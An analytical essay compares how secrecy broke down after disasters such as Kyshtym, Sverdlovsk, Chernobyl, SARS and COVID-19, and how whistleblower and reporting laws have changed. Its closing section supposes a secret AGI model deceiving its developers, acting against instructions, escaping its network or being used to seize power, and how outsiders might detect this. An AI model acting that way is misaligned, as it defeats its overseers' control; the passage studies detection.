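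Some democracies contained COVID-19 as well as China did. Taiwan recorded only seven deaths in 2020 without a general lockdown, and New Zealand eliminated its first outbreak with a strict one. Both are islands and could close their borders more easily than most countries, but they show that containment did not require a dictatorship. China's success also came after the weeks of delay, when it had far more infections to control. Interviewed in *A professor's unique position helps him unravel the early days* (Steimer, 2024), Dali Yang argued that in an open system doctors and laboratories would have told journalists about patients with no link to the seafood market.

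Clark also praised Vietnam's Communist government, which reacted quickly to SARS. Vietnam's response and Poland's iodine programme after Chernobyl show that dictatorships do not always hide danger. But SARS reached Vietnam and Singapore from Hong Kong, and Poland's fallout came from the Soviet Union, so these governments could announce the danger without admitting that they had caused it. The Soviet and Chinese officials who stayed silent were dealing with disasters that had begun under their own control. Authoritarian governments may therefore respond more quickly and openly to dangers from abroad than to those that begin at home. A few cases cannot prove this, but it fits them better than the claim that such governments are generally good or bad in emergencies.

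In Clark's view, Chinese officials covered up SARS mainly because they were competing for foreign investment, and elected politicians also worry about frightening investors away. This is another reason not to blame dictatorship alone.

### Attempts, duration and cost

Dictatorships and democracies both try to hide danger, and the evidence does not establish which tries more often. The international comparisons detect only false figures that stayed in the official record, so they miss officials who considered falsifying a figure but decided against it, and those whom an auditor soon caught. The well-known cases are also a poor way to count attempts, because democracies have more journalists to uncover them.

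There is better evidence that concealment lasts longer under authoritarian governments. Martinez found that governments exaggerate most where nobody can check them, which suggests why, and an independent official's investigation exposed New York's undercount. Windscale is the exception. Britain had a free press and an elected parliament in 1957, but Macmillan could still withhold the report for as long as he liked, because the reactor belonged to a weapons programme and few outsiders could challenge the decision.

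The punishment for speaking out also differs, though the evidence is individual cases that nobody has counted systematically. In March 2020 Brett Crozier, the captain of an American aircraft carrier, wrote a letter pleading for help with an outbreak on board. It leaked to a newspaper, and the navy removed him from command within days. Democracies do punish people for warnings, but Crozier did not have to sign a police confession, as Li Wenliang did, and was not detained, as Jiang Yanyong was after his second letter. This difference, too, was smaller at Windscale. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act of 1911, an official who gave the Penney report to a newspaper could have gone to prison.

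## What made a warning get out and take effect?

Secrecy about Chernobyl, SARS and COVID-19 broke down within days or weeks. It lasted much longer for three other disasters: an explosion of nuclear waste in the Urals in 1957, an anthrax leak in the same region in 1979, and the spread of HIV among villagers who sold their blood in China's Henan province.

### Kyshtym, 1957

On 29 September 1957, a waste tank exploded at Mayak, a secret plant that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, explain that the tank's cooler had broken down in 1956 and that its design made repairs impossible. The plant's specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling. Water evaporated from the waste for more than a year, leaving explosive salts, and a spark from a faulty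 instrument probably set them off. Most of the radioactivity fell near the plant, and the rest spread up to about 300 kilometres, well inside the Soviet Union. The authorities moved about 10,000 villagers without telling them why, some within two weeks and others after almost two years.

The CIA had heard about the accident by 23 May 1958, when it received a report that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion, which they said was widely known at home. The agency kept this secret for nearly 20 years, until a campaign group obtained the documents, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. A few stories also reached Western newspapers in 1958 and 1959, but they drew little attention.

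The disclosure that did attract attention was a passing remark by Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London. In *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), an article about dissident scientists for the magazine *New Scientist*, he mentioned that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals, killing hundreds of people. He gave the year as 1958 and blamed nuclear reactions, though the explosion was chemical. Sir John Hill, chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "a figment of the imagination".

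Patterson (1979), reviewing Medvedev's later book on the accident, describes how Medvedev set out to prove from published Soviet research that it had happened. In 1958 Medvedev had turned down a job studying the contaminated area because he would have had to submit to censorship, so he knew the names of some scientists who had accepted. Those names disappeared from the journals until the late 1960s, when censors began to allow papers about "experimental" contamination in unnamed places. Medvedev showed that the contamination was far too heavy and widespread for an experiment. In one case it had killed whole stands of mature trees. Soviet scientists had presented some of this work at a 1971 conference in Geneva, in a session chaired by Sir John Hill, and nobody asked a question about it.

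Lev Tumerman, an eyewitness and former head of a Moscow laboratory, also corroborated Medvedev's account in a letter to the *Jerusalem Post* in December 1976. In 1980 three American scientists analysed the Soviet papers for themselves and agreed that there had been a major accident, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*. One of them, Stanley Auerbach, had previously disputed Medvedev's deductions. But *Analysis of the alleged Kyshtym disaster*, a 1982 report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, still blamed general Soviet carelessness and rejected the idea of a waste explosion. Soviet scientists published their own account in 1989.

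### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979 at least 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October, and early in 1980 it described a release from a secret military site near the city. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts went back to their satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military laboratory called Compound 19. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten infected meat.

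Insiders in Sverdlovsk had reason to doubt this. A local health official named Romanenko later said that he and his colleagues had noticed the pattern of cases immediately but were not free to say so (Southeast Missourian's *A secret tragedy*). Without their evidence, independent scientists abroad found it hard to choose between the two governments' accounts. Medvedev, who had been right about Kyshtym, questioned whether a military accident had caused the anthrax outbreak (Medvedev, 1980). Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review its evidence, found the second-hand reports unconvincing. In 1989 he told the US Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

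Meselson began asking to visit the city in 1983 and got there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, still had preserved tissue from 42 victims. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reports that all 42 had bleeding lymph nodes in the chest, while only nine had them in the gut. This suggested that the victims had breathed in spores rather than eaten contaminated meat.

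His team then worked out where the spores had come from. They interviewed families, read gravestones and used a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to pay compensation (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). They mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of the locations lay in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, with Compound 19 at its northern end. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Airport records showed that the wind had blown in this direction for most of Monday 2 April and rarely did so again that month. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes that began that Monday beside the laboratory.

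Meselson had changed his mind, but in 1998 a Russian general in charge of defence against biological weapons was still denying that the laboratory was responsible.

### Henan

In the early 1990s the government of Henan encouraged poor villagers to sell blood plasma. Collectors often reused needles, and they pooled the blood left over after removing the plasma and injected it back into the sellers so the sellers could recover and sell again sooner. As many as a million people caught HIV, according to The Advocate (2003). Shuping Wang, a doctor and researcher in the province, found the virus in plasma sellers in 1995 and warned the health authorities, who closed collection stations the following year but did not tell the public why.

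Gao Yaojie, a retired gynaecologist in the provincial capital, learned of the epidemic through a patient in 1996. She visited villages, handed out leaflets and talked to journalists, and by 2000 foreign newspapers were reporting the story. The authorities sometimes confined her to her home, and in 2009 she left for the United States.

Wan Yanhai, a former health ministry official, therefore supplied written evidence that officials knew about the epidemic, rather than the first news of it, when he published Henan's internal report on an e-mail list in 2002. According to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, the report had reached him anonymously and documented 170 deaths. POZ's *Wan Free* attributes his release from detention that September partly to foreign pressure, including a threat by the Global Fund, an international health charity, to withhold grant money.

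In August 2003 the authorities arrested Ma Shiwen, the deputy director of Henan's disease control centre, and accused him of sending a secret report to AIDS activists. According to Pomfret (2003), in *China Detains Health Official for Publicizing AIDS Coverup*, the report showed that officials had known about the epidemic years before the government acknowledged it. The authorities released Ma without a trial on 16 October, just before the American health secretary visited China.

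### Ruthenium and a missile

In two recent Russian cases, instruments provided the first evidence of a radioactive release. In late September 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began to detect ruthenium-106, a by-product of nuclear fuel, in amounts too small to harm anyone there. European scientists compared the readings with wind records and traced the cloud to the southern Urals. Russia's weather service later reported high readings near Mayak, the plant where the waste tank had exploded 60 years earlier. The Russian government denies that any accident happened.

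On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five people. The defence ministry announced an explosion that day but said radiation levels were normal. But the nearby city of Severodvinsk had reported a brief rise in radiation on its website, in a notice it soon removed. Two days later the state nuclear company admitted that the accident had involved a radioactive power source. American officials believe the device was a nuclear-powered cruise missile, but Russia has not confirmed this. International stations built to detect nuclear tests recorded the explosion, but several of those inside Russia stopped sending data within days.

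### Eight cases compared

The last column of the table gives the time until a public report of the disaster attracted wide attention abroad. For the epidemics, this time starts from Wang's tests in Henan, the first known SARS patient in Beijing, and the first hospital report in Wuhan.

| Case | Trace across a border | Insider | Outlet beyond the state's reach | Corroboration | Division among leaders | Outside body entitled to ask | Time until disclosure |
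|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | None recognised | Exiled biologist with second-hand knowledge | *New Scientist* | Eyewitness; Soviet research papers | None known | None | 19 years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | None | Unnamed sources; later, two pathologists | Émigré newspaper | Satellite images; later, autopsies and wind records | Yes, from 1990 | None with powers of inspection | About 10 months |
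| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout | None at first | Swedish authorities and press | Readings in several countries | Over wording | None with powers of inspection | 2 days |
| HIV in Henan, 1990s | None recognised | Retired doctor; former ministry official | Foreign press; e-mail list | Internal government report | None known | None | About 5 years |
| SARS in Beijing, 2003 | Infected travellers | Semi-retired senior army surgeon | *Time* | Other hospital staff | Yes | WHO, but China had no treaty duty to report SARS | Under 6 weeks |
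| Ruthenium, 2017 | Radioactive cloud | None known | European monitoring agencies | Readings in many countries | Weather service and nuclear company differed | IAEA, but without powers of inspection | About a week |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Shock waves | None at first | Foreign press and monitoring stations | City's radiation readings | City and military differed | Test-ban organisation, but without powers of inspection | Same day |
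| COVID-19 in Wuhan, 2019 | Infected traveller, after disclosure | Hospital doctors; unknown leaker | ProMED | Official notices | City and national agencies differed | WHO, under binding rules | 4 days |

Every case in the table had an outlet beyond the state's reach, but this is almost true by definition, since a disaster that nobody abroad could report would not be in the table. An outlet is also not enough, because Western newspapers printed stories about the Urals in 1958, yet the accident remained obscure for another 18 years. Every case also had corroboration, but it often came after the disclosure and helped people believe it.

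The time until disclosure varies most with whether the disaster left a physical trace abroad. In the five cases with such a trace, the news came out in less than six weeks. In the other three, it took between ten months and 19 years. But the cases differ in other ways too, and eight cases are far too few to separate the effects of the six conditions. Even if each condition were reduced to yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations.

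A deeper problem is that the table can include only disasters that became known. Suppose that ten secret disasters leave traces abroad and ten do not, and that outsiders learn of all ten in the first group but only three in the second. Their list would contain 13 disasters, ten of them with traces, and would wrongly suggest that most secret disasters leave traces abroad. The number of missing cases is unknown. In 1971, a Soviet biological weapons test beside the Aral Sea caused a smallpox outbreak that infected ten people and killed three. It became widely known only in 2002, so a similar table drawn up in 2001 would have left it out.

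The missing cases probably make the gap in delays look smaller than it is, because the secrets that last longest are the least likely to be in the table. They also make it impossible to tell whether long secrecy has become rarer. The three most recent cases all came out quickly, but all three left traces abroad, and a disaster from the same years that left no traces abroad might still be secret.

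### Did rank protect Jiang?

High rank was not enough to protect an insider from punishment. Jiang Yanyong suffered little after he exposed the SARS figures, but he held the same rank in 2004, when the authorities detained him for his letter about Tiananmen Square. Ma Shiwen, a senior provincial official, spent about two months in custody, while Li Wenliang, a much younger doctor with no official post, received a written reprimand. Rank may still have helped, since these cases involve different offences and different years.

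Medvedev's article contains a better example of a protected insider. In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the leading Soviet nuclear physicist, gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a petition from several hundred people. It called for the restoration of genetics, which the state had suppressed. One reason was that genetics was needed to understand the dangers of radiation. Khrushchev was furious, but according to Medvedev he could not act against Kurchatov, who had powerful backing. The state also needed Kurchatov for its weapons programme. Medvedev had been a leading geneticist, but the state put him in a psychiatric hospital over a book about the suppression of his field.

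Being needed may therefore protect an insider better than rank does. This would also fit Jiang's case, since the government could use accurate SARS figures but not his letter about Tiananmen. Kurchatov, however, took his petition privately to the country's leader, so his case doesn't show how Khrushchev would have treated him if he had given it to a foreign newspaper.

Jiang's rank made his statement more credible, but none of the three quickest disclosures in the table relied on a senior insider's name. They came from instruments in Sweden, sensors in Severodvinsk, and leaked official notices in Wuhan.

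### A trace or a person?

Chernobyl is the best evidence that physical traces matter more than insiders, since fallout exposed the accident before any insider spoke to foreigners. SARS in Beijing is evidence against this, because Jiang could reveal how many patients were in the city's military hospitals, which no one could have learned from infected travellers. In Wuhan, the leaked notices circulated more than a week before an infected traveller was found in Thailand.

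An insider can also matter when there is no physical trace. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how he told the British about the programme's enormous scale and its work on genetically engineered germs. Western governments had suspected such a programme for ten years because of Sverdlovsk. Within seven months of his defection, the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow, and Western experts first visited the programme's sites in January 1991. But Pasechnik had to leave the country to speak safely, and the governments he told were already inclined to believe him.

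The ruthenium case shows how little a physical trace can explain without an insider's account. No insider is known to have publicly described what went wrong, and outsiders still have no confirmed explanation.

A trace that stays inside the country can also be useful if someone preserves it. Meselson's team used the pathologists' tissue samples and the gravestones in Sverdlovsk to reconstruct a wind-borne release that had happened on a single day 13 years earlier. Soviet journals described the dead trees near Mayak long before anyone abroad understood what had killed them. In both cases, outsiders needed people who had kept the evidence or knew how to interpret it.

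### Getting out and taking effect

A warning takes effect when someone who can reduce the harm acts on it, even in secret. In Sverdlovsk, health workers gave antibiotics to patients' families and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people eligible in the worst-affected district. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees. But the official story still did damage by directing people's attention to meat. The vaccination campaign covered the district's own clinics, so it would have missed reservists who had breathed in spores there on 2 April and gone home to other parts of the city. People were still falling ill in May, and officials could have warned the public about the air and told the reservists to seek treatment early.

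After the Kyshtym explosion, officials secretly bought and destroyed contaminated produce, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Kyshtym Explosion*. Medvedev's disclosure came 19 years later, too late to help anyone avoid the first fallout. Since the early 2000s, villagers whom the state never resettled have sued for compensation, with little success.

Sverdlovsk also shows that division among leaders helps when the side that wants more openness is strong enough to insist on it. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected on 10 January, and the foreign ministry, too weak to insist, withdrew its wording the next day. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, publicly blamed the military for the outbreak. He had been the region's party chief in 1979 and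 said that officials had deceived him. Yeltsin had both the power to speak and an interest in blaming a system that had just collapsed.

Outside bodies could not make anyone answer their questions truthfully. After the protest of May 1990, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." WHO's inspectors in Beijing had access to hospitals, but staff had hidden patients from them. Meselson's team had no legal right to enter Sverdlovsk, but once the authorities let them in, they could talk to families and examine tissue without relying on an official's word.

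In Henan, Wang's internal warning may have prevented more infections than the later publicity, because it came while the collectors were still at work. But closing the stations quietly did not let infected villagers know they had HIV. They needed that information to seek care and protect their partners, and many had to wait for Gao's leaflets or the newspapers.

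## Would an insider be safer, or better heard, today?

Governments changed the rules after each of the three disasters. Two treaties now require states to report nuclear accidents and dangerous outbreaks, and since 2025 Chinese law has offered rewards and immunity to people who report a new disease. The treaties can help foreigners learn of a disaster, but they do little for the engineer or doctor who knows about it first.

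### The nuclear treaty of 1986

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) at a special session. It took effect on 27 October, thirty days after three states agreed to be bound by it.

A state must report an accident involving a facility or activity on the convention's list if the accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", fuel plants, waste facilities and the transport of nuclear fuel. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, and states may choose whether to report accidents involving them.

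The state must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, either directly or through the IAEA. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather, radiation readings and protective measures. The treaty provides no penalty for staying silent, and the IAEA cannot send inspectors uninvited. Another state can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the silent state opted out of this when it joined.

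Under these rules the Soviet Union would probably have had to notify its neighbours by Sunday 27 April 1986, when it was already evacuating Pripyat. The alarm at Forsmark came the next morning. Even now, the rules would not require a country to report an explosion like the one at Mayak in 1957, because the known fallout stayed inside the country. The ruthenium cloud of 2017 crossed borders, but in such small amounts that Russia could have admitted to an accident and still argued that it had no duty to report it.

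The duty to notify therefore applies mostly to accidents that foreign instruments would detect anyway. By giving notice, a state can still inform other countries sooner and explain the cause. But it can legally keep a purely domestic accident secret from them.

### WHO's right to ask

During SARS, the International Health Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members adopted a much broader version in May 2005, and it took effect in June 2007 (Bahrain Ministry of Health, *International Health Regulations (2005)*). Officials now have to assess whether any health event has a serious impact, is unusual or unexpected, could spread abroad, or might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two apply, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.

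The pneumonia in Wuhan arguably met the first two conditions by 30 December 2019. But the 24 hours start only once the state has assessed the event, so a city that keeps an outbreak from the national authorities can delay the deadline.

WHO can use reports from insiders and other sources even if the government concerned has not come forward, but it must first ask that government to verify them. It must also share the information it received, and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified", so an insider who writes to WHO is not guaranteed anonymity.

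In November 2023 this procedure worked quickly. ProMED posted an alert about pneumonia among children in northern China, and WHO formally asked for details the next day. Chinese officials replied within 24 hours that known pathogens, such as influenza viruses and *Mycoplasma* bacteria, were responsible. This was an easy test, because the officials had nothing embarrassing to report.

The previous winter, China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022 and for weeks reported only a few dozen deaths. Italian health officials tested passengers on two flights from China to Milan and found that almost half were infected. In early January WHO publicly criticised China's narrow definition of a COVID-19 death, and on 14 January the Chinese government reported almost 60,000 hospital deaths over about five weeks. WHO was more willing to contradict China in public than it had been in January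 2020. But its criticism may not be why China revised its count, since people in China could see that hospitals and crematoria were crowded.

If a government refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other states, and its director-general can declare an international emergency over the government's objections. But it cannot force its way into a hospital or punish anyone for lying.

In June 2024 the member states amended the regulations, after discarding or weakening many of the more than 300 proposals. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), but the United States, one of the 196 member states, rejected them. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reports that WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert. The declaration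 encourages governments to act but does not compel them, and the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, concluded that the amendments gave WHO no new powers. The amendments also set up a committee to help states follow the regulations, but it cannot punish states that don't.

WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in 2025, as Burci (2026) notes in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. It can open for signature only after they adopt an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting benefits, such as vaccines. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Even once in force, it will give WHO's secretariat no authority to dictate a country's laws or policies.

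The search for the origin of COVID-19 shows how little outsiders can do when a government withholds records. In early 2023 Chinese scientists uploaded genetic data from the Huanan market to an international database, and foreign researchers downloaded the files before they became unavailable. In June 2025 WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. The Chinese government says it has shared its data openly.

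Outsiders have better tools than they had in 2003. They can detect an outbreak sooner, compare viruses within hours and demand an explanation under a treaty. But they still need the government's cooperation or an insider to find out what happened in a particular laboratory.

### China's promise to people who report

In October 2020 China's health ministry proposed that people who lawfully report an outbreak be protected from liability. The legislature adopted the change four and a half years later, on 30 April 2025, in the revised *Law on the Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases* (2025), which took effect on 1 September. Yang thinks it took so long mainly because the government's approach to COVID-19 was still changing, and admitting early mistakes was awkward while leaders were celebrating zero-COVID as a success.

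Hospitals must now report a new or unexplained disease within two hours. The local disease control centre then has two hours to verify the report and pass it on. The local disease control department must then immediately inform the local government, the health authorities one level up and the national authorities. A city's leaders should therefore no longer be able to decide whether the national authorities learn of an outbreak.

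The Chinese text published by the Qinghai Health Commission provides for rewards for people who promptly report a new or unexplained disease. If an investigation finds no outbreak, the person who made the report is not legally liable. Nobody may interfere with a report, and a hospital that does can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) and, in serious cases, lose its licence. In *April 2025*, a newsletter about China's legislature, Changhao (2025) calls the immunity a safe harbour but notes that it covers people who report lawfully.

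A second law, the *Public Health Emergency Response Law* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and extends the same immunity to reports of mass poisonings and unexplained illness in groups of people. It also allows county governments to bypass their immediate superiors in an emergency. China Daily's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025) quotes Wang Yue, a professor of medical ethics and law, as saying that the provisions "encourage proactive reporting". Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) connected an earlier draft of the law with calls for better reporting rules after the Wuhan outbreak.

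Both laws require people to report to official bodies, such as hospitals, disease control centres and local governments, so they protect internal warnings but not disclosures to anyone else. The table shows how the laws would apply to what people did in Wuhan.

| Action in 2019–2020 | Probable position under the 2025 laws |
|---|---|
| Zhang Jixian reports unexplained pneumonia to her hospital | Immune from legal liability and possibly eligible for a reward |
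| Ai Fen phones her hospital's infection office | Immune from legal liability |
| Ai Fen and Li Wenliang send the laboratory result to classmates | No immunity |
| A district official tells a doctor to wait for permission to report | Illegal interference |
| An unknown person posts the health commission's notices online | No immunity |
| Zhang Yongzhen agrees to publish the virus's genome | No immunity |

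Li might have a defence even without immunity. The infectious-disease law punishes people who "deliberately" fabricate or spread false information about an outbreak, and Li believed the disease was SARS. The fine for an individual is at most 1,000 yuan. But the law leaves the criminal code and the police's public-order powers in place, and the police made Li sign a reprimand.

A promise of no legal liability also does not stop a hospital from scolding a doctor like Ai or holding back her promotion. Her hospital could argue that it was punishing her for the photograph she sent to a classmate rather than for her telephone calls. The penalties for interference also depend on higher authorities correcting lower ones. They could have helped in December 2019, when local officials withheld information from the national agency, but they would not have helped a scientist resist the national ministry's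 order of 3 January 2020.

The reforms do deal with some failures of 2003 and 2020. Military hospitals that treat the public must now report infectious diseases under the same rules as civilian ones, and the military's health department must inform the civilian authorities about outbreaks. In 2003 the army's hospitals in Beijing neither reported their cases under those rules nor informed the civilian authorities. County and city governments must publish the number of cases and deaths during an outbreak and can issue warnings themselves, so a mayor could no longer say, as Wuhan's did, that he had to wait for permission.

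Yang also describes new ways for warnings to reach the authorities without going through a doctor's boss. People can report suspicious illnesses by hotline or through the WeChat messaging service, and a scheme announced in February 2026 offers rewards to the first person to report a major outbreak. Officials must also monitor visits to fever clinics, online sales of medicines and public opinion. Yang gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether China will respond better next time, because the system has improved but officials may still fear that passing on bad news will hurt their careers. This fear matters most in the first days of an outbreak, because nobody can yet prove that the danger is real.

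### "Work secrets"

These laws encourage doctors to tell the authorities more, but a revised secrets law gives them more reason not to tell anyone else. WilmerHale reports that the legislature adopted it on 27 February 2024, after two readings instead of the usual three, and that it took effect on 1 May. The revised *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* keeps the old definition of a state secret but writes the Communist Party's leadership over secrecy into the statute.

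China's broadened law on state secrets adds a category of "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would cause "certain adverse effects if leaked", according to Al Jazeera's *China broadens law on state secrets to include ‘work secrets’*. Government bodies and other work units must protect them under separate rules. The law firm Winston & Strawn says in *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* that the category has no clear definition.

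Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the revision mainly clarifies the law and is not meant to increase the risks for people doing business in China. This may reassure a foreign company, but not a doctor at a public hospital or an engineer at a state-owned plant, whose employer must keep work secrets. A list of patients could easily count as a work secret. The doctor might have to report it to the authorities within two hours and also keep it from journalists.

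### Zhang Zhan and other cases

Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer from Shanghai, travelled to Wuhan in early 2020 and posted videos and reports about the outbreak. Police detained her that May, and in December a Shanghai court sentenced her to four years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". According to *张展 Zhang Zhan*, an entry in a rights group's database (Prisoners of Conscience Data, Mainland China), she went on hunger strike for more than six months, and guards force-fed her through a tube and tied her hands around the clock.

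She left prison in May 2024 and began to campaign for other activists. Police detained her again that August. Prosecutors accused her of posting "false information" on Twitter and YouTube that seriously damaged China's image. On 19 September 2025, less than three weeks after the new infectious-disease law took effect, a court sentenced her to another four years. The authorities kept diplomats and journalists out of the courtroom. CNA (2026) reports that she shared the first Liu Xiaobo Human Rights Award in July 2026, while still in prison.

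Zhang was an outsider who had to travel to Wuhan to learn what was happening there. Police had detained her in 2019 for political protests, so her reporting from Wuhan may not fully explain even her first sentence. Her case still shows what can happen to someone who takes information about an outbreak directly to the public. Fang Bin, a Wuhan businessman who filmed body bags outside a hospital, served three years in prison. Zhang Yi, a volunteer who spoke to foreign reporters and campaigned for Fang's release, received repeated police warnings, according to Prisoners of Conscience Data, Mainland China's *张毅 Zhang Yi*. His arrest in Lhasa in July 2026 was over a photograph of the Dalai Lama, not COVID-19.

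Chinese authorities still regularly use the charge they brought against Zhang Zhan. Newtalk (2026) reports that a Beijing court sentenced the photojournalist Du Bin to 18 months after police detained him for the same offence. Jing Shuren, a security guard who helped others claim unpaid wages, received four years. China Digital Times (2026) writes in a commentary that his posts about the unpaid wages were true. If so, telling the truth does not reliably protect people who speak in public.

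The evidence about insiders is thinner. In April 2024, Zhang Yongzhen, the virologist behind the first published COVID-19 genome, camped outside his Shanghai laboratory after his institution told his team to leave. The institution said the building needed renovation for safety reasons. A few days later, Zhang announced that it had tentatively agreed to let the team keep working there. The dispute came more than four years after he released the genome, and there is no proof that the two were connected.

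No well-known case has yet tested the immunity promised in 2025. A doctor who reports a false alarm and suffers no punishment is unlikely to make the news, so the lack of such stories does not mean the promise has failed. The harder test will come when a doctor reports a real outbreak that local leaders want to hide.

### Russia since 2022

On paper, Russian insiders have an advantage over Chinese ones. Russia's 1993 law on state secrets forbids officials to classify information about the state of the environment or about disasters that threaten people's health. In the 1990s an insider could also win in court. Alexander Nikitin, a former submarine officer, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on the Northern Fleet's nuclear waste. The security service arrested him for treason in 1996, but a court acquitted him in 1999.

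After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its parliament introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the armed forces. That July it criminalised confidential cooperation with a foreign or international organisation if the aim was to harm Russia's security, and in 2023 it raised the maximum sentence for treason to life. Prosecutors also declared Bellona "undesirable" that year, so anyone in Russia who worked for it as Nikitin did would now risk prosecution for that alone.

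Official approval may not protect a scientist who talks to foreigners. In 2022 and 2023 the security service arrested three specialists in very high-speed flight from one institute in Novosibirsk. Colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's papers and lectures for secrets and found none. Courts still sentenced two of them for treason, Anatoly Maslov to 14 years and Alexander Shiplyuk to 15. None of the three had been warning of a danger, but an engineer who wanted to would have good reason to fear the same charge.

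Foreigners have gained access to one dangerous site under Russian control, the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. The IAEA has stationed experts there since September 2022 and regularly publishes what they see, though it has complained that they could not enter some parts of the plant. But outsiders lost another source of information in 2025, when Russia's statistics agency stopped publishing the monthly figures for births and deaths that researchers need to estimate excess mortality.

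A Russian engineer who wants to disclose a danger is therefore in a worse position than Nikitin was. A Chinese doctor who finds an unexplained disease has more legal protection than Zhang Jixian had in 2019, but only for reporting it to the authorities. If they ignore the report, the doctor would take much the same risk by sending it to a journalist as Jiang Yanyong took.

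## Could outsiders tell that a secret AGI project had gone wrong?

The government that funds, directs or can command an AGI project, here called its sponsor, could forbid anyone to talk about it. The project would train a *model*, the program at the core of an AI system, by running calculations on many thousands of specialised chips for months. Foreigners can see the buildings that hold such chips, but the model is a set of computer files, and most of what could go wrong with it would happen inside the project's network.

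### What could go wrong

The model might be able to do dangerous things, such as break into computers or design pathogens. Developers discover these abilities by testing, and the results are only files, so outsiders would have nothing to notice until somebody used one of the abilities.

The model might also deceive its developers or act against their instructions. Inside a closed network, this would leave traces only in the project's own records. If the model reached outside computers, their owners might find signs of an intruder.

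A spy or hacker might steal the model by copying its files. The originals would stay in place, so even the project might not notice. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that keeping a model from foreign governments would take unprecedented security. A foreign intelligence agency could test a stolen copy for faults, but it would have good reason to keep quiet about any it found. The CIA kept quiet about the Kyshtym explosion for nearly 20 years.

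The sponsor, or a faction within it, might use the model to seize power. Outsiders would see the arrests and decrees, but probably not AI's part in them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recommends watching procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings for signs that an institution's AI has outgrown its intended role, but an authoritarian government can classify such records.

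### What a satellite can see

Chips turn electricity into heat, so outsiders can estimate how much computing goes on inside a building from its cooling equipment. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI used this method to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts and its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. To judge which buildings were running, the analysts looked for the blur of spinning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the site at roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

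Construction at Horinger was public. It began after an official ceremony, and the local government announced when one of the buildings was finished. Even though some sites are this public, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites.

Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how the visible signs disappear:

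| Capacity in H100s | Electricity | Visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling towers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

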